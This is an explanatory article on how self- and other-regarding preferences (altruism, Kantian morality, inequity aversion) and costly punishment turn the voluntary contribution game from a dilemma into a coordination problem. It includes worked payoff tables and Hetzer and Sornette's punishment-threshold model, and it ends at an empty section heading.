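# Defection or coordination: how self- and other-regarding preferences shape the evolution of voluntary contributions

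## What is a voluntary contribution game, and what does it mean for behaviour in it to evolve?

A voluntary contribution game models a group whose members can each pay for something that benefits all of them. Each player decides how much of their money to put into a common pot, without knowing what the others will do. The pot then grows by a fixed factor, and all players share it equally, including those who put in nothing. Economists also call this a public goods game, after goods such as street lighting or common defence, which people can enjoy whether or not they paid. The game is a standard tool for studying cooperation because what is best for the group conflicts with what earns each member the most.

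In evolutionary game theory, a whole population plays the same game over a longer run, and ways of playing that earn more become more common. In some models contributions fall to the minimum, while in others players come to match one another's contributions and a positive level can last. The outcome depends on the rules of the game and on whether the players care only about their own earnings.

### The game and its payoffs

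Let n be the number of players, e the sum each one starts with, and mᵢ the amount that player i pays in. The multiplier g is the factor by which the pot grows. Player i ends up with

πᵢ = e − mᵢ + (g/n) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Each member gets back g/n, the per-head return, for every unit that anyone contributes. The game is a dilemma when g lies between 1 and n. The group as a whole then gains from each contribution because g is above 1, but the contributor loses because g/n is below 1.

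In three laboratory experiments, four players had 20 units each and contributions were multiplied by 1.6, so each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every player, including the giver. Fehr and Gächter reported one of these experiments in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999). Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, later used all three to test a theory of how contributions evolve. For each unit contributed, the giver loses 0.6 and the other three players gain 1.2 between them, so the group gains 0.6. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the earnings are as follows.

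| Players who pay 20 | Each payer earns | Each non-payer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A payer who stops paying moves one row down and one column to the right, and always gains 12, going from 32 to 44, for example, or from 24 to 36. Paying nothing is therefore the best choice for a player who wants only money, whatever the others do. Yet four such players earn 20 each, when they would have earned 32 each if they had all paid.

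In this game, "voluntary" means that players choose how much to contribute; they don't choose whether to belong to the group. *The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) analyses a different game, in which people may stay out and receive a fixed income instead. When many people stay out, the remaining groups are small, and in a group smaller than the multiplier g, a contributor gets back more than they paid in. Since a group needs at least two members, this can happen only if g is above 2. In that case, contributors, defectors and those who stay out replace one another in endless cycles. If g is 2 or less, everyone stays out, apart from brief bursts of cooperation. The same would happen in the running example, where g is 1.6, if its players could leave.

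### How a way of playing spreads

The usual rule for change in a population is the replicator dynamics. Write xᵢ for the share of the population that plays strategy i, Fᵢ for that strategy's average payoff and F̄ for the average payoff of everyone. Then

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (Fᵢ − F̄)

A strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the average and less common when it earns less, at a speed that depends on the size of the gap. Births and deaths or imitation can produce this pattern. Hauert and colleagues describe players who occasionally compare earnings with a randomly chosen player and, if that player earns more, copy them with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population, this copying yields the same equation for how strategies spread. "Evolution" can therefore mean a change in customs within one generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's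 *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) treats this meaning as common in the social sciences.

Now suppose that everyone is self-regarding, that a share x of the population pays 20 and the rest pay nothing, and that groups of four form at random. Either type meets three companions who together pay 60x on average. A contributor earns 0.4 × (20 + 60x), which is 8 + 24x. A defector keeps the 20 and earns 20 + 24x. The gap is 12 at every value of x, and the replicator equation becomes

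rate of change of x = −12 × x × (1 − x)

This is negative whenever both types are present, so the share of contributors falls towards zero. The average payoff, 20 + 12x, falls from 32 to 20, even though each person who switches does better by switching. Partial contributions also disappear. At any common level, someone who contributes one unit less than the rest earns 0.6 more, so each level gives way to a lower one until contributions reach zero.

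We can also measure the defector's advantage within a single group, where a defector finishes the full 20 ahead of a contributor because both receive the same share of the pot. Across the population, the advantage is only 12, because a contributor gets back 8 of the 20 they put in, and a defector in the same position would not receive that 8. Both measures favour defection in the plain game, but the choice between them matters once members can punish one another. Hetzer and Sornette base their model on the comparison with group-mates.

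Evolutionary stability is a different sort of test, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into wide use in 1973. It does not track a population through time. It asks whether a strategy, once everybody plays it, can hold out against a few newcomers who play something else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the definition, a strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, one of two conditions holds:

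- σ earns more against σ than μ does; or
- the two earn the same against σ, but σ earns more against μ than μ earns against itself.

Paying nothing satisfies the first condition, because everyone in a population of non-payers earns 20, while a lone newcomer who pays 20 earns 8. Paying 20 fails, because everyone in a population that pays 20 earns 32, while a lone newcomer who pays nothing earns 44.

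The two approaches do not always agree. Under the replicator dynamics, a population made up entirely of contributors never changes, because the equation cannot introduce a strategy that nobody plays, but adding a single defector is enough to change it. Modellers therefore usually add mutation, which introduces a small amount of new behaviour, and Hetzer and Sornette do too.

### Dilemma and coordination game

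The decline to zero comes from the payoff structure of the dilemma, and other games are structured differently. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) compares two small games. Each entry is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 | 2 |

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
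| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player contribution game. Its payoffs are those of a game in which each player starts with 3, contributes all or nothing and faces a multiplier of 4/3, except that 1 is subtracted from every payoff. Defecting is better in both columns. The stag hunt, which goes back to a story in Rousseau, is a coordination game, in which the best choice is whatever the other player chooses. Two hunters together can catch a stag, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and anybody can catch a hare without help. "Everyone hunts stag" is evolutionarily stable because hunting stag then yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3. "Everyone hunts hare" is also stable, because hunting hare then yields 3 and hunting stag yields 0.

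When there are two stable states, the starting point determines which one the population reaches. If a share p of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 4p on average and a hare hunter earns 3, so stag hunting grows when p is above three quarters and shrinks when it is below. A population that starts with 76 per cent stag hunters ends up all hunting stag, while one that starts with 74 per cent ends up all hunting hare. The starting points that lead to a stable state are its basin of attraction. Here the hare state's basin covers three quarters of the starting points, though everyone would be better off in the stag state.

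Skyrms argues that under the replicator dynamics, a population of hare hunters cannot switch to hunting stag, because when nearly everyone hunts hare, hare hunting has the highest payoff and any small group of stag hunters dies out. Random shocks can move the population to stag hunting, but they can also move it back, and when shocks are small it spends almost all its time hunting hare.

The size of a basin may also depend on how people learn. Hauert and colleagues compared three learning rules in a contribution game with punishment and reputation. The basin of the cooperative state was largest under the replicator dynamics and smallest when players switched straight to the best available reply. According to *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt*, a basin can, in extreme cases, be arbitrarily small under one learning rule and arbitrarily large under another. Claims about how many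 cooperators a population needs to reach the cooperative state should therefore specify the learning rule.

Repetition is the classic way to turn a dilemma into a coordination game. Skyrms lets two people play the prisoner's dilemma above with a 0.6 chance of a further round each time, and allows two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. On average over the whole game, two conditional players earn 7.5 each and two defectors 5 each. When the types meet, the defector earns 7 and the conditional player 4. Each strategy is now the best reply to itself, so conditional cooperation pays only if the other player is likely enough to do the same. It spreads once it makes up more than two thirds of the population.

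When strangers play a game only once, repetition can't produce the change, so it has to come from something else, such as punishment or what the players care about. Unlike the choices in a stag hunt, contributions can take any value from 0 to 20. If matching the others becomes the best choice, players may still settle on low contributions, because a common level of 5 may be as stable as one of 15.

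### What players care about, and how fast it changes

The discussion so far has assumed self-regarding players, who care only about their own material payoff. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, call a preference social, or other-regarding, if it also depends on the payoff of at least one other person. An altruist puts a positive value on what others earn and will give something up to raise it, while a spiteful or envious person puts a negative value on it and will give something up to lower it. People with disadvantageous inequity aversion dislike earning less than others, and those with advantageous inequity aversion dislike earning more. A well-known formula by Fehr and Schmidt gives each dislike its own weight. Hetzer and Sornette use a version of disadvantageous inequity aversion that also accounts for what each person contributed, so a member who gave as much as the others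 but earned less has a grievance. Reciprocal people respond to kindness with kindness and to unkindness with unkindness. Guilt-averse people dislike letting others down.

In their review, Fehr and Charness find that a large majority of people have some preference of this sort and only a minority are purely self-interested. They also note that cooperation is often extremely low in the last round of repeated public goods experiments. So a population can consist mostly of people who care about others and still end up contributing almost nothing.

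Contributions can fall within an hour or so during an experiment without any change in preferences, because people see what others do and adjust. Preferences themselves change more slowly, over generations or at least over long periods of cultural learning. Economists call this slower process indirect evolution: a preference shapes behaviour, behaviour produces material payoffs, and those payoffs determine whether the preference spreads. A taste for fairness therefore spreads according to the material payoffs it brings, regardless of the satisfaction it gives. Norman (2004), in *Dynamically Stable Preferences*, modelled both processes together, with fully rational players who act on their biases while the replicator dynamics change those biases.

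When they analyse experiments, Hetzer and Sornette separate the two speeds by treating the willingness to punish as a constant that evolved over tens or hundreds of thousands of years. In support, they report that the pattern of punishment in the first round does not differ detectably from the pattern over all rounds (p = 0.31). This fits a stable trait but is little evidence of where the trait came from. In the model, they deliberately set aside the difference between what players want and what selection favours. Players try to earn more than others in their group, and evolutionary success is measured in the same terms. This keeps the algebra short, but it also means that their account of how fairness preferences arise needs separate checking.

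Hetzer and Sornette's main claim is that the game has two regimes once members can pay to reduce the earnings of those who contributed less. Where punishment is weak, players earn more by contributing less than the others, and contributions fall to a floor. The floor is slightly above zero because players must cover a fixed cost of living from their earnings in the game; at a multiplier of 1.6, each unit of that cost requires a contribution of about 1.67. Where punishment is strong enough, players do best by matching the others, and contributions settle at the median of what players expect from one another. Hetzer and Sornette argue that purely self-regarding players never punish enough to leave the defection regime, while players averse to disadvantageous inequity do, and that in the long run such players take over a self-regarding population. The existence of a threshold follows from algebra,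 but it is much less obvious that preferences determine which side of it a population ends up on, or that a few fair-minded members could move the rest across it.

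## Which other-regarding preferences turn the dilemma into a coordination problem?

In Hetzer and Sornette's model, players come to match one another because they can punish, but some preferences have a similar effect without punishment. In the running example, a contributor loses 0.6 on each unit whatever the other three players do, so a willing contributor must be getting something other than money in return. If that benefit outweighs the loss regardless of what the others do, the player gives and nobody has to coordinate. A coordination problem arises only when giving is worthwhile if the others give but not if they don't. Altruism, one kind of moral reasoning and a dislike of inequality can all make people give, but in this game only the dislike of inequality makes giving depend on what the others do.

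### Altruism

An altruist adds to their own payoff a fraction λ of what everyone else earns:

Uᵢ = πᵢ + λ × (sum of the other players' payoffs)

A contributed unit costs the giver 1 − g/n and brings each of the other n − 1 players g/n. Giving is worthwhile when λ × (n − 1) × g/n exceeds 1 − g/n, which rearranges to

λ > (n − g) / (g(n − 1))

With n = 4 and g = 1.6, the threshold is 2.4/4.8, or 0.5. The giver loses 0.6 on each unit contributed, which is half of the 1.2 that the other three players gain in total.

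This condition does not depend on what the others contribute. A player with λ above 0.5 gives all 20 units even when nobody else gives anything, and ends up with 8 while the others have 28 each. If λ is below 0.5, the player gives nothing even when everyone else gives everything. Altruism therefore replaces one dominant strategy (a choice that is best whatever the others do) with another. In a mixed group, the altruists give and the self-regarding players don't, however many there are of each.

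The threshold depends on group size. If the per-head return stays at 0.4 while the group grows from four to ten, each unit contributed benefits nine other people instead of three, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. If the multiplier stays at 1.6 instead, the per-head return shrinks to 0.16 and the threshold rises to about 0.58. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) reports experiments in which larger groups cooperated more in a public goods game but less in a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Neither inequity aversion nor a simple model of concern for the group's welfare predicts both results. According to the paper, the models' predictions differ because a wish to maximise group welfare favours cooperation in large public goods games, while inequity aversion works against it in the many-player prisoner's dilemma.

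Altruism avoids the coordination problem here only because the game is linear. In a prisoner's dilemma, let R be the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, T the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. An altruist who expects cooperation will cooperate if λ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), and one who expects defection will cooperate if λ is at least (P − S)/(T − P). In a linear contribution game, a player gains the same amount by withholding whatever the other player does, so T − R equals P − S and the two thresholds coincide.

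In an example from *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017), T = 10, R = 8, P = 4 and S = 0. An altruist then prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if the weight they put on the other player's payoff is above 1/4, and with a defector if it is above 2/3. Two altruists with a weight between those thresholds will both cooperate or both defect, depending on what they expect each other to do. If R is 6 and P is 2, the thresholds swap, and an altruist with a weight between them wants to do the opposite of what the other player does.

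Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, extends this to players who know how altruistic they are but not how altruistic the other player is. When P − S is larger than T − R, the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about people's altruism can support either full cooperation or full defection. This result follows from the two thresholds above. Hashidate's proposition for players who know each other's altruism is less reliable, because in the same range of payoffs it implies that completely selfish players cooperate, even though defection is their dominant strategy.

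### Acting as if others would do the same

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a person, homo moralis, who mixes self-interest with a concern for what would be right if everyone acted alike. At one extreme is homo oeconomicus, who considers only their own material payoff, and at the other is homo kantiensis, who does whatever would yield the highest material payoff if everybody did it. *Evolution and Kantian morality* (Alger and Weibull, 2016) extends the idea to groups of any size. In the simplest version, a person picks the action that would earn them the most if each other member independently copied it with probability κ, the degree of morality. The copying is hypothetical, and the moralist knows what the others will actually do. Alger and Weibull derive this preference by asking what selection favours when people tend to meet their own type.

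In the contribution game, a moralist who gives one more unit loses 1 − g/n and imagines κ × (n − 1) others doing likewise, each of whom returns g/n. Giving is worthwhile when

κ > (n − g) / (g(n − 1))

The moralist's threshold is the same as the altruist's, 0.5 in the running example. An altruist with λ = 0.5 values the 1.2 that others actually gain at half, or 0.6. A moralist with κ = 0.5 imagines 1.5 extra contributors on average and values the 0.6 they would bring in. Neither person's choice depends on what the others actually contribute, so there is nothing to coordinate.

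Altruists and moralists also behave alike in some nonlinear games. In Alger and Weibull's public goods game with diminishing returns and rising costs, a group of altruists and an equally moral group settle on the same contributions. In a prisoner's dilemma, moralists can sustain cooperation if κ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), while altruists need λ of at least (T − R)/(R − S). These thresholds are equal when T − R equals P − S.

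Altruists and moralists behave differently in a game that is already a coordination problem. In a stag hunt, suppose each hunter gets 4 from hunting stag together, 3 from hunting hare and nothing from hunting stag alone. If everyone hunts hare, an altruist who switches to stag loses 3 and leaves the other hunter's 3 unchanged, so even a strong altruist won't switch. A moralist imagines the other hunter following with probability κ, and so values the switch at 4κ, compared with 3 for hunting hare. If κ is above 0.75, the moralist switches, and "everyone hunts hare" is no longer stable. Alger and Weibull prove the same contrast for larger groups. If each companion who follows the better convention is worth a to a player, and each who follows the worse one is worth b, the worse convention can survive among altruists of any degree, but among moralists only if κ is at most b/a. This kind of morality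 can therefore remove a coordination problem, but it does not create one in the linear contribution game.

### Disliking unequal earnings

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, express inequity aversion as a utility function:

Uᵢ = πᵢ − (α/(n − 1)) × Σ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − (β/(n − 1)) × Σ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0)

The sums run over all the other players. The weight α measures dislike of being behind, and β measures dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β) and that β lies between 0 and 1. In a two-player comparison, someone with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer partner. Someone with β = 1 would throw a dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 would give up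 a dollar to take 1.25 dollars from a richer opponent.

Because everyone receives the same share of the pot, a player who gives one unit less than another finishes one unit ahead. Suppose the other three players in the running example each give 15, and the fourth has α = 1 and β = 0.8.

| Own contribution | Own earnings | Loss from inequality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29.6 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
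| 15 | 29.0 | 0 | 29.0 |
| 16 | 28.4 | 1.0 | 27.4 |

The player does best by giving 15 if the others each give 15, and 5 if they each give 5. Giving one unit less than everyone else gains the player 1 − g/n but loses β in discomfort at being ahead, so it leaves the player worse off when g/n + β is above 1. Giving one unit more loses 1 − g/n plus α in discomfort at being behind, so it always leaves the player worse off. If every member of the group has g/n + β above 1, any common contribution from 0 to 20 is therefore an equilibrium. At a per-head return of 0.4, this requires β above 0.6.

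Fehr and Schmidt prove that giving nothing is a dominant strategy for a player with g/n + β below 1. Such a player loses 1 − g/n by giving a unit and gains at most β in return, when every other member is contributing more. A high α can't change this, because being behind is never a reason to give more.

The table below compares the three kinds of preference in the two-player prisoner's dilemma from Skyrms. The entries are utilities. Each other-regarding player is above the relevant threshold, and the self-regarding row shows the plain payoffs.

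| Player | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect on a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect on a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Altruist, λ = 0.6 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Moralist, κ = 0.6 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Inequity-averse, α = β = 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The altruist and the moralist prefer to cooperate whether the other player cooperates or defects. The inequity-averse player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, which makes the game a stag hunt.

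A formula in Fehr and Charness's review helps to explain the difference. It describes a person by the weight they put on the other player's payoff, which can differ depending on whether they are ahead or behind. The formula can be extended to four players by putting a weight w on the average payoff of the other three and 1 − w on one's own. Giving a unit then changes utility by w − 0.6. An altruist with λ = 0.5 always has w = 0.6. An inequity-averse person with β = 0.6 also has w = 0.6 when ahead of everyone, so the two thresholds describe the same degree of generosity towards people who have less. When behind, the altruist keeps this weight, but the inequity-averse person's w drops to −α, which makes their best contribution depend on what the others give.

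### How many self-regarding members a group can carry

Now suppose that f members of the group never give, while the other n − f all contribute the same amount and share the same α and β. A giver who cuts their contribution by one unit gains and loses in three ways:

- they save 1 − g/n in money;
- they fall one unit less far behind each of the f non-givers, which is worth αf/(n − 1);
- they move one unit ahead of each of the n − 1 − f other givers, which costs β(n − 1 − f)/(n − 1).

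Giving holds up as long as the cost exceeds the two gains, which rearranges to Fehr and Schmidt's condition:

f/(n − 1) < (g/n + β − 1) / (α + β)

The left side is the share of non-givers among the other members of a giver's group. In the running example, a single non-giver makes this share 1/3. With α = β = 0.9, the right side is 0.3/1.8, or about 0.17, so giving breaks down. If three members give 20 and one gives nothing, each giver earns 24, which is 20 less than the non-giver, and has a utility of 18. A giver who stops earns 36, which is 20 more than each of the two remaining givers, and has a utility of 24. That giver therefore stops, and the remaining two have even more reason to do the same.

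Fehr and Schmidt show that the right side of the condition is below half the per-head return when α is at least as large as β and β is below 1. At a return of 0.4 the limit is 0.2, and one non-giver in a group of four puts the left side above it. In the only equilibrium everyone gives nothing, however much the other three care about equality. A group of four can sustain contributions with one self-regarding member only if the per-head return is above 2/3, which means a multiplier above about 2.67.

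If the givers have α = β = 0.9, a return of 0.75 is enough to keep three of them giving alongside one non-giver. The right side becomes 0.65/1.8, or about 0.36, just above 1/3. Each giver earns 45 and the non-giver earns 65, so each giver has a utility of 39. A giver who stopped would earn 50 but have a utility of 38, so all three keep giving. If there were two non-givers, the remaining givers would stop. The numbers below use the same preferences.

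| Per-head return | Largest tolerable share of non-givers | Non-givers tolerated in a group of 4 | Non-givers tolerated in a group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 1 | 3 |

The weights α and β have opposite effects on cooperation. Dislike of being ahead (β) creates the coordination problem, because without it nobody has a reason to match the others' contributions. Dislike of being behind (α) makes cooperation fragile. In the group with a return of 0.75, raising α from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers the right side of the condition to 0.325, and players now resent free riders enough that a single non-giver ends all giving. Once players can punish, the same resentment can support cooperation, because it makes them willing to pay to punish free riders.

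A group can also lose its cooperation without a committed free rider. At a return of 0.4, with α at least as large as β, a player in a group of four never wants to give more than the lowest of the other three contributions. Raising a contribution above just one of the others changes utility by −0.6 + 2β/3 − α/3 per unit, which is negative for every permitted value of α and β. If everyone gives 20 and one member slips to 12, the others' best reply is 12. Nobody then gains by raising their contribution alone, which lowers utility by 0.6 + α per unit. In Hetzer and Sornette's coordination regime, contributions settle at the median of what players expect from one another, whereas here the lowest contributor sets the level. With a return of 0.75 and α = β = 0.9, each player would instead match the second-lowest of the other three contributions, which is their median.

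Doubt about others can reduce contributions as much as actual free riding. Suppose that players must give everything or nothing, and that a player thinks each companion will give nothing with probability q. Because the utility function is linear, giving is worthwhile only if q is below (g/n + β − 1)/(α + β), the same limit that applies to the share of actual non-givers. In the running example, someone with α = β = 0.9 stops giving once they think each companion has more than a one-in-six chance of giving nothing. All four players may have β above 0.6 and still give nothing because each doubts the others too much. Hashidate finds a related effect among altruists in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who distrust their own estimate of the other's altruism give more weight to the pessimistic case, and may defect even when the estimate is correct and would justify cooperating.

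If uncertainty holds people back, letting one player move first should help. Fehr and Schmidt point out that in a prisoner's dilemma played in sequence, a second mover with g/n + β above 1 matches the first mover's choice. Even a selfish first mover then has a reason to cooperate. They cite two experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who chose simultaneously, and second movers very often responded in kind. Altruists above their threshold would cooperate whether play was sequential or simultaneous, so the difference is evidence that many people cooperate conditionally. It doesn't show that inequity aversion is the reason, because people who repay kindness would behave the same way.

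### Do people dislike being ahead enough?

In the running example, inequity aversion can support cooperation only if all four players have a β above 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt estimated how β varies across people from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. About 40 per cent of proposers offer half, and Fehr and Schmidt gave this group a β of 0.6. They gave the rest values of 0 or 0.25. At a per-head return of 0.5, a typical value in the experiments they reviewed, β has to exceed only 0.5. The chance that four randomly chosen people all have a β of 0.6 is 0.4⁴, or 2.56 per cent, so almost every group should give nothing.

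At a return of 0.4, the assumed β of 0.6 equals the threshold, so even the most inequity-averse group would be indifferent between matching the others and undercutting them. An offer of half in the ultimatum game shows only that a proposer's β is above 0.5, so the data can't establish whether these people are above or below the threshold.

More recent estimates suggest that the average person's β is well below the threshold of 0.6. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. A person with that β would match the others' contributions only if the per-head return was above 0.67. Estimates of β also tended to be lower when they came from strategic games than from individual choices, and contributing to a common pot is a strategic decision. However, β varies a great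 deal between people, and the outcome for a particular group depends on whether all of its members exceed 0.6.

Nunnari and Pozzi also cast doubt on the assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. In the studies that measured both, α was larger than β in only 57 of 140 pairs of estimates. The limit of half the per-head return depends on this assumption, so a group might in principle tolerate more non-givers than Fehr and Schmidt allow. In the running example, however, few values of α and β would make this possible. With a return of 0.4, three givers would put up with one non-giver only if α were below 2β − 1.8. This requires β above 0.9, unless α is negative, meaning that a person is glad when others are ahead.

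Fehr and Schmidt set out to explain behaviour that is mostly free riding. In the experiments without punishment that they reviewed, 73 per cent of the 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round. Their theory explains these subjects better than the other 27 per cent, whose behaviour they attribute partly to randomness in human choice. Unconditional altruism fits the same data less well. At a per-head return of 0.75, an altruist in a group of four needs a λ of only 0.11 to give everything, and even less in a group of ten. Yet in an experiment by Isaac and Walker with that return and groups of both sizes, 57 per cent of subjects gave nothing in the last round.

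One possible explanation, that most people barely care about strangers' earnings, fits badly with other experiments. Fehr and Charness report that people who can divide a sum of money as they like typically give about 20 per cent of it to an anonymous stranger. They also note that people turn down unequal offers in the ultimatum game, which lowers both players' earnings. A fixed positive weight on others' payoffs can't produce both the gifts and the refusals, but a weight that changes with who is ahead can.

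## How does punishment create two regimes, and where is the threshold?

In the plain contribution game, a player always earns more by contributing less than the others. Punishment can change this, even for a player who cares only about earnings, because group members can cut a low contributor's earnings by more than that player saved by contributing less.

Hetzer and Sornette add a second stage to the game. Once everyone has contributed, all the members see what the others gave and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. A player who gave mᵢ spends k × (mᵢ − mⱼ) on punishing each member who gave a smaller amount mⱼ, and that member loses r times the sum spent. The propensity to punish, k, is thus the number of units a player spends for each unit of shortfall. The punishment efficiency, r, is 3 in the running example. Leaving out the initial endowment, player i gains or loses

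fᵢ = −mᵢ + (g/n) × (m₁ + … + mₙ) − kr × Σ max(mⱼ − mᵢ, 0) − k × Σ max(mᵢ − mⱼ, 0)

The third term is what player i loses to punishers, and the fourth is what player i spends on punishing others.

Suppose that k is 0.1, three players give 15 and the fourth gives 5. The pot pays each of them 20, so before any punishment the three have 25 each and the fourth has 35. The three then spend 1 unit each on punishing the shortfall of 10, which leaves them with 24. The fourth loses 9 and ends up with 26, which is 2 more than the others have but 3 less than the 29 the fourth would have earned by giving 15. Whether undercutting was worthwhile therefore depends on whether the fourth player's earnings are compared with the others' earnings or with that 29.

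In the model, people punish out of habit, without considering after they see the contributions whether punishing is worth the money. Every member of the population has the same k, which Hetzer and Sornette interpret as a norm shared within a culture. Groups in which only some members punish work differently. Hetzer and Sornette assume that spending on punishment rises linearly with the shortfall because average spending roughly did so in the three experiments they use. Some players in those experiments also punished people who had given more than they had, which the model leaves out.

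### Giving one unit less than the rest

To find the threshold, we start with a group in which everyone gives the same amount, then have one member give one unit less. In the running example, this changes earnings as follows:

| Effect | Undercutter | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution saved | +1 | 0 |
| Smaller pot | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Punishment | −9k | −k |
| Total | 0.6 − 9k | −0.4 − k |

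The undercutter loses 9k because three punishers each spend k and each unit spent does 3 units of damage. Each punisher loses only the k it spends, so the undercutter's lead over each of them is 1 − 8k. Without punishment, the lead is the full unit that the undercutter kept. It shrinks as k rises and disappears when k reaches 0.125.

With any group size and punishment efficiency, the undercutter's earnings change by 1 − g/n − (n − 1)rk, and each other member's change by −g/n − k. The lead is 1 − k × ((n − 1)r − 1), so the regime threshold is

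k† = 1 / ((n − 1)r − 1)

At the threshold in the running example, the undercutter keeps 1 unit and loses 1.125 to punishment. The loss has to be larger than the saving because each punisher also loses the 0.125 it spends on punishing. The saving, the loss and the punishers' spending are all proportional to the shortfall, so the threshold is the same whether a player withholds 1 unit or 20.

Success in the model means getting ahead of one's group-mates, so contributions fall if k is at or below k†, which is the defection regime. If k is above k†, undercutters fall behind, and the population is in the coordination regime.

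The threshold is lower in larger groups and where punishment is more efficient.

| Group size | k† when r = 2 | k† when r = 3 | k† when r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.023 |

In a larger group, an undercutter faces more punishers, so each can spend less, but their total spending hardly changes. With r = 3, total spending at the threshold is 0.375 units per unit of shortfall in a group of four and 0.346 in a group of ten. The low threshold in large groups therefore depends on all the other members punishing.

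Computer simulations show a similar effect of punishment efficiency when k is free to change. In *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment*, Darcet and Sornette simulated players who each kept the same contribution and k until they made a loss, then changed them at random. Players dropped out when they ran out of wealth. In groups of eight with a multiplier of 1.6, contributions stayed near zero when r was small, because strong punishers were rare and lost a lot by punishing. When r was large, cooperation was stable, and even a lone strong punisher could promote it without losing too much. At intermediate values of r, the average contribution varied widely between runs.

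### The floor in the defection regime

Below the threshold, contributions fall until players can barely cover their fixed cost of living, c. If everyone gives m and the multiplier is g, each player gets back gm and makes a profit of (g − 1)m. This profit covers the cost of living only if m is at least c/(g − 1), which is 5 units when g = 1.6 and c = 3.

This floor is the lowest average contribution at which a population can survive, but individual players can still gain by giving less. Suppose four players each give 5, nobody punishes, and each makes exactly the 3 units they need to live on. If one player gives 4 instead, that player makes 3.6 and the other three make 2.6 each, which is too little to live on. In a laboratory, where nobody has to live on their winnings, the floor is zero.

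### Many possible levels in the coordination regime

Above the threshold, a player who gives less than the common amount earns less than the rest of the group. In the running example, a player who gives more also earns less. Someone who gives one extra unit loses 0.6 on the contribution and spends k on punishing each of the three others, or 3k in total, because they have now given less. Each of the three gains 0.4 from the larger pot and loses 3k to punishment. The generous player's earnings change by −0.6 − 3k and each of the others' by 0.4 − 3k, so the generous player is 1 unit behind at any value of k.

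Neither kind of change raises a player's payoff, so any common contribution between the floor and 20 can last. Four players who all give 5 earn 23 each, while four who all give 15 earn 29. Nobody punishes in either group, because all members give the same amount. The threat of punishment keeps contributions at either level once a group reaches it. Which level a population reaches depends on where it starts and, according to Hetzer and Sornette, on what its members initially expect of one another.

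Hetzer and Sornette conclude that players aim for the median of these expectations, but their equations support this only for some values of k. Let a be the share of the other members who give more than a particular player. In the running example, giving one more unit changes that player's position relative to the average of the others by 8ak − 1, so it improves their position when a is above 1/(8k). At k = 0.25 this limit is one half, and the player aims for the median. At k = 0.15 it is five sixths, so the player aims for an amount that most of the others exceed.

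If the player knows what the other three will give, the best contribution changes in steps.

| Propensity to punish | Best contribution | If the others give 5, 10 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | As little as possible | 0 |
| 0.125 to 0.1875 | The lowest of the other three | 5 |
| 0.1875 to 0.375 | The median of the other three | 10 |
| Above 0.375 | The highest of the other three | 15 |

Just above the threshold, cooperation is as fragile as it was among the inequity-averse players who couldn't punish. If one member gives less, the others do best to follow, but if one member gives more, they do best not to. Random changes therefore tend to lower contributions over time, and the population may end up contributing very little. Once k is above 0.1875, one member giving less no longer leads the others to do the same, and above 0.375, one member giving more can lead the others to raise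 their contributions.

This is one case of a general problem with explaining cooperation by punishment. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* argues that punishment and other pressures within a group can stabilise almost any behaviour, including food taboos, clothing customs and harmful practices such as female genital cutting, so it proposes that competition between groups selects the norms that benefit the group. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this conclusion premature. It traces the idea that punishment can stabilise anything to a model by Boyd and Richerson in which punishers also punish cooperators who fail to punish, and doubts that real people do this. Hetzer and Sornette's game avoids that assumption because players punish only low contributions, but it still has many stable contribution levels because the first person to give more falls behind.

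### Earning more, or earning more than the others

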